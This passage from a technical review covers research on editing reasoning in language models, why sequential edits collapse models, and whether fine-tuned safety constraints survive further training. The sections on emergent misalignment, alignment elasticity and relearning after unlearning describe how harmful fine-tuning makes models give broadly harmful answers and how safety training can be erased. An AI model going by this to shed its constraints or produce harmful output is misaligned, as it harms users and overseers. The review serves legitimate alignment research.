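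When the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the correction carried over to more questions with the same pattern but also spoiled more answers to questions with other patterns.

To find out why edits spill over, they located a circuit for each pattern using *edge attribution patching*, which estimates how much each connection between components contributes to an answer. They ran the model on the original question and on a changed version that has the same premises but asks only about one of them, so that the model can answer by recalling it. If v is the signal that passes along a connection, then

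estimated effect = (gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to v) · (v in the changed version − v in the original)

A strongly negative result means swapping in the signal from the changed version would make the right answer much less likely, so the connection probably matters for the inference. The gradient gives estimates for all connections without a separate run for each. Lei and colleagues averaged the estimates over ten questions per pattern and kept the top 5 percent of connections as the circuit.

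They then compared circuits. With w_i and w_j for the importance of a connection in the circuits for patterns i and j, one measure is

distance = 1 − Σ min(w_i, w_j) / Σ max(w_i, w_j)

Suppose three connections have importances of 4, 2 and 0 in one circuit and 2, 2 and 4 in the other. The smaller values for each connection add up to 4 and the larger ones to 10, so the distance is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Identical circuits have a distance of 0, and circuits that share no connections have a distance of 1. The paper lists two further measures, but one is algebraically the same as this one.

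The closer the circuits for two reasoning patterns were, the more an edit to one pattern changed accuracy on the other. This held across random seeds, subsets of the data and amounts of editing. Lei and colleagues call this relationship the "Circuit-Interference Law" and describe interference as proportional to circuit overlap.

The evidence for the "law" is a correlation, so the word is too strong. Patterns with overlapping circuits are probably also similar in other ways, such as the form of their premises, and that similarity could cause both the overlap and the interference. The researchers also measured interference as the absolute change in accuracy, which counts improvements to other patterns as well as damage. Since every edit taught the model correct logic, some of the interference may have been helpful.

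### Separating circuits before the edit

If overlap causes interference, pulling circuits apart before an edit should reduce it. Lei and colleagues developed a method called REdit to do this. It first fine-tunes the model with a *contrastive* loss, which rewards similar circuits for questions with the same pattern and different circuits for questions with different patterns:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(i, i⁺)) / (exp(sim(i, i⁺)) + Σ_j exp(sim(i, j))) ]

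Here i and i⁺ are two groups of questions with the same pattern, each j is a group with a different pattern, and sim measures how similar the connection importances of two groups are. The loss falls as the circuits for i and i⁺ become more alike and as the circuits for i and j become less alike.

Three additions limit side effects and help the reshaping carry over to new patterns. First, REdit takes several trial steps on each of a few patterns, then moves the weights a little towards the average of the results, which favors changes that suit more than one pattern. Second, it penalizes changes to predictions the model already gets right. Third, it halves the part of each update that would directly affect the model's loss on the questions. After 200 rounds of reshaping, REdit applies an ordinary LoRA edit on one question.

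The table gives the results in percent for Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. The first row is the model's accuracy before any edit.

| Method | Level 1, generality | Level 1, locality | Level 2, generality | Level 2, locality | Level 3, generality | Level 3, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.7 | – | 53.2 | – | 45.1 | – |
| LoRA | 63.8 | 84.9 | 58.4 | 91.5 | 50.1 | 92.3 |
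| ROME | 67.8 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 93.1 | 51.5 | 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 87.0 | 58.8 | 93.3 | 54.2 | 92.2 |
| REdit | 74.1 | 94.3 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 55.0 | 94.4 |

At level 1, a LoRA edit raised accuracy on the rest of its pattern by only 3.1 points, compared with 13.4 for REdit. Part of REdit's gain came from reshaping alone, which made the model somewhat more accurate, especially at level 1. At level 3, REdit's lead over AlphaEdit in generality was 0.8 points, less than the reported margin of error. ROME did better than LoRA on both measures but failed more often on the edited question. Lei and colleagues suggest that ROME changes too small a part of the model, since reasoning depends on components outside the middle MLP blocks.

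REdit also had the highest generality on arithmetic word problems and on questions about dates. Every method did worse on the arithmetic problems than on logic. On the date questions, REdit reached 57.6 percent, compared with 44.2 percent for LoRA. In Gemma-3-1B, a smaller model from another family, REdit had the highest generality at all three levels of the logic test. Its benefits extended to patterns left out of the reshaping.

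The reshaping results are better evidence about overlap than the original correlation because Lei and colleagues changed the circuits. After reshaping, circuits for different patterns were further apart, and edits spread more within a pattern and interfered less with other patterns. But the reshaping was combined with the two protections for existing behavior. Without either one, locality at level 1 fell from 94.3 to about 90 percent, roughly halfway back to LoRA's score. The paper doesn't report a version with the protections but without the contrastive loss, so it is unclear how much separating the circuits improved locality.

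The experiments give limited evidence on whether general circuits are harder to edit, mainly because every edit corrected a mistake. Before editing, the model answered only 45 to 61 percent of three-choice questions correctly, so it may not have had a reliable general circuit for many of these patterns. The experiments therefore test how to strengthen a rule that a model applies inconsistently. Overturning a rule it applies reliably, for instance by training it to accept an invalid inference, could be much harder. Lei and colleagues also did not make a matching set of edits to facts. Those edits might interfere in the same way when their circuits overlap, and the result would then be about overlap rather than reasoning in particular.

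Rules are also difficult to edit when they can be stated in several forms. Wang and colleagues, who edited formulas such as the geometric mean, traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Formulas and verbal descriptions depended mostly on earlier layers, while worked instances depended more on middle layers. Their method therefore edits early layers for the formula and its description, and middle layers for instances. It changed rules more consistently than methods designed for single facts. The choice of layers may not explain this improvement, because Hase and colleagues found that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit facts. Still, the result suggests that changing even a simple rule may require several coordinated edits.

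### Editing inside and outside a task's circuit

An older paper, *What Do the Circuits Mean?* (Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024), compared how easily new facts could be added to different parts of GPT-2 XL. To find the weights that mattered most for a task, such as judging whether "A cat is a kind of animal" is true, the researchers trained a mask that kept half of the weights while reproducing the model's answers as closely as possible. They called the kept half the circuit and the rest its complement.

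Next, Ge and colleagues set either the circuit or its complement to zero and fine-tuned the other half on 198 false facts, such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog". The circuit learned them far less well than the complement. The median probability of the new answer was about 0.04 percent in the circuit and 99 percent in the complement (negative log-probabilities of 7.78 and 0.0126). Before editing, the circuit had given the true answers a higher probability than the complement did. They described the circuit's resistance to editing as similar to human confirmation bias.

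The control experiments complicate this interpretation. When the weights were split at random, both halves learned equally well, so the difference was not due to chance. But a circuit for a grammar task, matching words like "this" and "these" to their nouns, also resisted the false facts, although it had no obvious connection to them. The full model learned the false facts best, even though it contains the circuit that supposedly resists them.

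Setting half of a model's weights to zero also creates a network with no practical use, and a task that is hard to train in that network may be easy to train in the intact one. For example, Zhao and colleagues got their best results in an intact model by training only the circuit. Both experiments concern facts, and neither compares memorized with general computation. They differ in how they define the circuit and how they treat the rest of the network.

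### Why repeated edits destroy reasoning

Results from *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering, seem at first to show that general abilities are fragile. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) changed facts one after another in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then tested its reasoning. Before editing, the model averaged 53.5 percent on five sets of mathematics problems and 54.2 percent on three broader tests. The editing method MEND trains a second network to calculate the weight changes, while RECT, like ROME, locates particular weights and edits them.

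| Method | Mathematics, 10 edits | Mathematics, 100 edits | Broader tests, 10 edits | Broader tests, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.7 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 45.1 | 0.0 | 50.4 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 52.9 |

None of these edits targeted reasoning, so the collapse isn't evidence of how hard a reasoning procedure is to change, or that reasoning is more fragile than memory. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, the edited facts themselves were lost. The model gave the new answer 80 percent of the time after one ROME edit, 43 percent after 20 edits, and 2 percent after 50. With MEMIT, the edits lasted longer, and the rate was 71 percent after 500 edits and 0 percent after 1,000.

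The best evidence that the editing method causes the damage is that another method, AlphaEdit, changed the same facts in the same reasoning model and left the model's accuracy almost unchanged. But in Llama 2 and Mistral models, a long series of AlphaEdit edits reduced recall of the edited facts to almost zero at both settings the researchers tried.

Ren and colleagues explain the collapse by the geometry of a model's internal activity. Some directions carry very little activity, so even a small disturbance along them is large by comparison. For direction k, they calculate

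R_k = √n × |c_k| / σ_k

where c_k is the change an edit causes along that direction and σ_k/√n is the usual size of the activity there, measured over n inputs. A change of 0.01 is negligible where the usual size is 10, but ten times the usual size where that is 0.001. Across sequences of ROME edits, larger values of this measure went with worse recall (a rank correlation of −0.86). But it doesn't explain why AlphaEdit is safer. After one edit to the reasoning model, the average R at layer 10 was 332 for both ROME and AlphaEdit, yet 100 edits destroyed the model's reasoning with one method and not the other.

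Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, point instead to the strongest directions in the weight matrices, which they link to general abilities. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, and protecting them substantially preserved general abilities through up to 20,000 edits. The two explanations suggest different remedies, though they don't directly contradict each other, since one is about activity and the other about weights.

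Another warning sign is a sharp rise in the norm of the edited weights, which *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports as MEMIT fails. Limiting the norm prevented any clear decline over more than 20,000 edits made one at a time. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds that methods that ignore earlier edits harm language understanding within a few hundred edits, whereas methods that give the same result as making all the edits together preserve it after 10,000. All of these remedies change how the editor writes facts, without making the model's circuits any less general.

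If someone used ROME to add 100 exceptions to a general circuit and the model collapsed, they would therefore learn little about the circuit. A fairer test would edit a rule using a method that can make 100 unrelated edits to facts without damaging the model. Even that comparison could favor facts because, as with CrispEdit, the restriction that makes AlphaEdit safe may also make rules harder to change. Lei and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's limited generality on logic to this restriction.

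### When written reasoning overrides an edit

Reasoning models seem harder to edit in one respect, because a single new fact is less likely to determine the answer. In Ren and colleagues' tests, single ROME edits succeeded 80 percent of the time in the ordinary Llama model and 36 percent in the reasoning model. With AlphaEdit, the rates were 83 and 43 percent. The two models differ in their training and in how long their answers could be, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Still, the reasoning model's written steps show how an edit can fail.

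In one case, Ren and colleagues changed the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek legend, to Dagobert. The model began with "Dagobert?", questioned the name, and after several more steps concluded that the father was Clovis I. The father in the legend is Oedipus, while Clovis and Dagobert were both Frankish kings. The edit had evidently moved the model to the wrong subject without making it settle on Dagobert, though Ren and colleagues describe the result as a conflict with older knowledge. Writing out reasoning steps helped Ye and colleagues' chat models use edited facts, but it also gives a model more opportunities to move away from the edit.

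In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied single edits to models that answer questions about images. The first of the three kinds of failure they describe is *structural collapse*, in which the model stops producing its reasoning in the required format. The reasoning model Vision-R1 never used the format correctly after it was edited with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE. But only 18.5 percent of its answers after LoRA edits were garbled or repetitive, so it could usually still write readable text. If the edits trained it on answers without reasoning, as edits to facts often do, they may simply have taught it to skip the reasoning.

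The second failure, *cognitive dissonance*, occurs when the new fact contradicts the image. For example, one edit labels a photograph of a distinctive library in Mexico as Brasenose College, Oxford. The model's output describes the building, points out the contradiction and rejects the new label. Huang and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and the written reasoning relied on the new fact. The table shows success rates (%) for LoRA and IKE on a different photograph of the same subject. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights.

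| Model | LoRA, no conflict | LoRA, conflict | IKE, no conflict | IKE, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 90.3 | 85.1 | 99.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 92.4 | 86.9 | 23.7 | 6.1 |
| Vision-R1 | 73.4 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 10.8 |

Huang and colleagues think the drop occurs because models can reason against the new fact. The LoRA results fit this explanation, since conflict lowered success by 30 points in Vision-R1 and by about 5 in the other two. The IKE results fit less well, because Qwen2.5-VL has no built-in reasoning format and rejected the facts even more often. IKE's failures also can't come from difficulty in changing weights, since IKE leaves the weights unchanged.

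The third failure, *shallow internalization*, comes from methods that store an edit under the exact input. GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate lookup table, succeeded 91.2 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-VL when the question and photograph were unchanged, and 0.2 percent when the question was reworded. The usual test of edit success would miss many of these failures because the model never has to write its own reasoning. The test supplies the words of the new answer one by one and checks whether the model predicts each next word.

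Huang and colleagues' system, CRANE, does not change the weights to edit individual facts. It looks up the relevant new fact and supplies it to a version of Qwen2.5-VL that they had trained, starting with 6,000 examples, to follow such facts even when the image contradicts them. This training is closer to changing a rule than to editing a fact, and its effect carried over to new facts, with a success rate of 96.9 percent in cases of conflict. The effect also spread too far. In about a third of the tests on unrelated images, the supplied fact influenced the model's reasoning or answer when the model should have ignored it.

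## Whether fine-tuned constraints hold on top of general abilities

CRANE's training taught a model to follow supplied facts, and this habit carried over to new facts. Developers rely on the same effect when they fine-tune a chat model to refuse dangerous requests. The fine-tuned model contains both the constraint and the circuits it restrains. If later training often uses those circuits but rarely the constraint, the efficiency account of stored exceptions suggests that the constraint will fade first.

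### A thin wrapper over an intact ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested what fine-tuning changes in small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some of the models by translating a program directly into weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a model learned to count the occurrences of a given letter in a string, usually the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b's instead. In some versions, every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more b than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting a's and adding one.

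They call such an addition a *wrapper*, a small transformation of the output of an existing ability. When b had been rare in pretraining and the fine-tuning steps were small, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's counting of a's and made it worse at its new task. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could usually still determine the number of a's.

Jain and colleagues also retrained models on the original task after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining regained the original ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A comparison model, pretrained to count b's, needed 4,500 steps and a larger step size to learn to count a's. The researchers describe models as reusing old abilities "after only a few gradient steps", but full recovery took much longer.

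Fine-tuning sometimes changed the old computation itself. In the models built from a program, larger update steps changed which letters the attention layer selected, provided the data offered no shortcut. The wrapper therefore results partly from fine-tuning in small steps on data that an old ability almost fits.

Jain and colleagues found similar results in small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for two of these models and for one whose pretraining data contained no twists.

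| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned in larger steps | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned in smaller steps | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models had a clear head start, but the third model had caught up by step 3,000. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers judged only a few stories at each point.

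Counting letters is a general ability, because the model does it for strings it has never seen. The experiments show that such an ability can survive underneath a constraint, but they don't show that it survives because it is general, and many memorized facts also survive ROME and MEMIT edits. *Representational Inertia* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuned layers in large language models can still process the earlier model's representations long after the model's behavior has changed.

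### A pull towards pretrained behavior

Constraints may come off easily simply because developers train them on so little data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that fine-tuned models are *elastic*, meaning that a little further training tends to move them back towards their pretrained behavior. Their theory treats training as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it briefly. It implies that a small disturbance harms the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, much as the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

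size of dataset × change in KL divergence ≈ the same for every dataset

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence here measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those in the dataset. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the disturbance would move the model 10,000 times further from the safety data.

To test this, Ji and colleagues saved Llama models at three points during fine-tuning and trained each version on the outputs of another. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later version learned from an earlier one than the reverse, though the gap was sometimes as small as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The evidence is suggestive, but the two directions used different texts, so the gap may reflect that some texts are harder for any model to predict.

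In a second experiment, they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples did better at first but turned negative faster. This rebound was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining data.

If elasticity is the main cause, a constraint is fragile because it was trained on little data, whatever kind of circuit it restrains. This effect is hard to distinguish from an effect of general circuits, because general abilities usually draw on large amounts of pretraining data.

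Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account in which pretrained behavior has no special status. They divide the effect of a fine-tuning step into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force that opposes the model's current tendency. In their simplest case, the rebound force on the probability of an acceptable answer is

−P × C₁ + (1 − P) × C₂

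P is the current probability of an acceptable answer. C₁ and C₂ measure how concentrated the acceptable and unacceptable answers are. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words. Suppose P is 0.9 and C₂ is 0.1. If the model always begins an acceptable answer with the same word, C₁ is 1 and the force is −0.89. If it is equally likely to begin with any of ten words, C₁ is 0.1 and the force is −0.08. By this reasoning, a constraint consisting of one stock refusal should be easier to reverse than one the model expresses in many ways.

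The theory also predicts that a model that has lost a trained behavior will relearn it faster than it first learned it, and experiments on safety and text tone matched this prediction. Later training can therefore leave traces of a constraint in the model, just as a constraint can leave traces of the ability it suppresses.

Direct tests of durability have had mixed results. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models that acquired good behavior partly during pretraining. After further training on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models had not fallen back to their level of alignment at the end of pretraining, although elasticity predicts that they would.

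*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) studies a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained to avoid self-interested misbehavior. Later training on harmless material could erase this constraint while leaving the model's abilities intact. The constraint lasted better if the model had first trained on documents about the principles behind it, or if the original fine-tuning had mixed in ordinary answers written by the model itself. Adding such answers only afterwards restored lost abilities but eroded the constraint. How and when a model learns a constraint evidently affects how well it lasts, even when the underlying ability is the same.

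### Identical outputs from different networks

A developer could avoid the problem by removing an ability instead of restraining it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model's outputs can remove an ability. They tried to remove Korean from a model that could use both English and Korean, and to remove multiplication and division from another model while keeping addition and subtraction. For each, they also trained an ideal model from scratch without the unwanted material.

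They then trained the original model to reproduce the ideal model's output probabilities, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the original model had unlearned almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained both models on the unwanted material, the original model regained the ability much faster than the ideal model learned it.

In contrast, a network trained from random weights to reproduce the same outputs acquired the unwanted ability about as slowly as the ideal model did. Distillation passed on the behavior but not the hidden ability, because the new network had never had that ability and the outputs didn't teach it. The method also worked when the teacher had gone through ordinary unlearning, although less well when that unlearning was poor.

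Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old network to discard. With larger values of α, the lost ability returned more slowly, but the repair required more computation. At its strongest, the method removed the ability as durably as retraining without the unwanted data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. On a pretrained model with 2 billion weights, it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about 5 percent, which Lee and colleagues attribute to using too little data for the repair.

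Only durability distinguished the constrained network from the freshly trained one. The two gave nearly the same answers, so the usual measures of edit success, generality and locality could not have told them apart. Lee and colleagues did not examine whether their models had memorized multiplication or computed it, so the comparison can't show which kind of ability is harder to remove.

### A narrow exception or a general disposition

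A constraint can itself be narrow or general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, using a harmful behavior as their test case. They fine-tuned chat models on bad medical advice, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and first saw it in models trained to write insecure code.

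In an early version of the experiments, about 40 percent of the model's answers to general questions were harmful, as was about 60 percent of its medical advice. Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data did not confine the harm to medical advice. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still gave harmful answers to general questions. When the data included enough good advice to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

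The researchers obtained a narrow version by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = error on the bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

When the penalty weight λ was large enough, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no harmful answers to the general test questions. A model can therefore learn the narrow behavior, but in these experiments ordinary training tended to produce the broad one.

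To find out why, Soligo and colleagues compared the changes that fine-tuning had made in each case. They tested *efficiency* by scaling each change up and down and measuring the loss on the bad medical advice at every size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller norm. They tested stability by adding noise:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

In this formula, x is the learned change, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. If y has the same norm as x, the noise alters the direction of the change but not its size. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ contains 80 percent of the original change. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. The researchers also removed the KL penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training. The model reverted to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

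Varma and colleagues use a similar notion of efficiency, but they apply it to whole circuits rather than to changes to a finished model. Neither solution is a memorized list, since both produced bad advice on medical questions that were not in the training data. The narrow solution is closer to a rule with a condition, and the condition may make it less efficient.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how that could work. The loss for a word to which the model gives probability p is −ln p. Suppose the narrow solution gives the expected word a probability of 0.9 when it recognizes a medical question, but only 0.001 in the 5 percent of cases when it doesn't. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 6.91, or about 0.45. A general solution that always gives the word a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, even though it is usually less confident. This explanation is speculative. Language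 models recognize medical questions easily, so it is unclear why the narrow solution would miss them so often.

The result suggests that a wanted constraint may also be more stable if the model learns it as a general disposition. To refuse one kind of chemistry question while answering all the others, a model has to learn a condition for when to refuse. A broad tendency to avoid helping people hurt themselves might not need a separate condition for each case. However, Soligo and colleagues kept training on bad medical advice after removing the penalty, and the general solution fits that data better, so their test doesn't show that a narrow constraint would disappear under unrelated training. The general solution also wasn't permanent, since a model that had learned it eventually moved to the narrow one when they added the penalty.

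De la Fuente and Conmy found one way to make a trained behavior carry over to more kinds of questions. They trained a small Qwen model to box its final answers, using only mathematics questions, and it then boxed 10.3 percent of its answers to other questions. When each training answer also included a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5 percent. But an irrelevant sentence in the same place raised it to 62.5 percent, which the researchers can't explain. They did not test whether the broader behavior also lasted longer.

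### How general the broad solution is

Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that the harmful training produces one general disposition in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They tested 12 combinations of models and harmful datasets on 822 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations. After fine-tuning, answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representations (average rank correlation −0.73). This correlation is based on average harmfulness across groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship is probably weaker for single prompts. They found no consistent relationship when they instead instructed the original models to act evil.

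The same content also caused about half as much misalignment, on average, when the researchers presented it as code instead of advice or conversation. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. But in an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found that the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77), while those from medical advice and insecure code were not (−0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

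These results are evidence against a single "evil" setting that any harmful data would switch on. They don't contradict the finding that confining bad advice to medicine takes extra effort, because a behavior can spread well beyond its training data and still weaken further from that data.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find a narrower solution without a penalty by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. No variation gave clearly better behavior on other questions at an equal or lower training loss, which fits Soligo and colleagues' account. But Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real answers from a chemistry forum, and even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones. So part of the effect may come from fine-tuning eroding earlier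 safety training rather than from a harmful disposition that spreads.

Researchers also disagree about how long the effect lasts. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, July 2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on alternating rounds of harmful and harmless financial advice. The model became broadly misaligned, but 40 harmless examples seemed to reverse this, and a second round of harmful advice failed to bring the misalignment back. They then noticed that the harmless answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

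Answer length therefore explains much of the recovery, but not the original misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. They conclude that the phenomenon is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. Their evidence comes from one model, mainly one kind of advice, and eight test questions, so it is a better reason to be cautious about earlier measurements than to reject the effect.

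### Well-learned tasks and the spread of a constraint

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), first posted in May, comes closest to testing whether the underlying computation affects a constraint. Askin and colleagues separated the subject of a prompt, such as medicine or sports, from the task, such as giving advice or summarizing. After harmful fine-tuning on one combination, misalignment spread more readily to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject.

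They then built an artificial version in which they controlled all the training. Each prompt was a sequence of steps, and each task was a rule for choosing which steps to repeat. Every task had an "aligned" and a "misaligned" version. In one task, the aligned answer was the last step and the misaligned answer was the first. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on both versions, fine-tuned it to give aligned answers everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to give misaligned answers in one subject.

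Across six tasks, the misaligned answers spread more to other subjects when the model had performed the task more accurately before this last step. This was partly because the change took hold less firmly in the harder tasks, but a weaker trend remained after the researchers allowed for that. The labels "aligned" and "misaligned" are arbitrary here, so the same pattern could apply to a constraint that developers want.

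Askin and colleagues suggest that a well-learned task may use the same computation in every subject, so a change made in one subject affects the others. A poorly learned task may use separate computations for different subjects. This would match Kim and colleagues' results, in which edits spread in the structured family models but not in the memorizing ones. If so, a general circuit would help a constraint apply to new cases but also make the constraint harder to limit to a few cases.

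However, Askin and colleagues did not look inside the model to see what it shared between subjects. They used accuracy as a stand-in for how well the model had learned a task, and the harder tasks may have differed in other ways. They also showed that retraining on aligned data from almost any subject and task reversed most of the misalignment in ordinary language models, so a change that spreads widely can be easy to undo.

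No study appears to have compared memorized and general computation under the same constraint. A researcher could do so with Kim and colleagues' two kinds of model by fine-tuning both to withhold the names of people's husbands, training them further on other relations, and measuring how soon each names the husbands again. Both kinds would need equally strong weight decay for the comparison to be fair.
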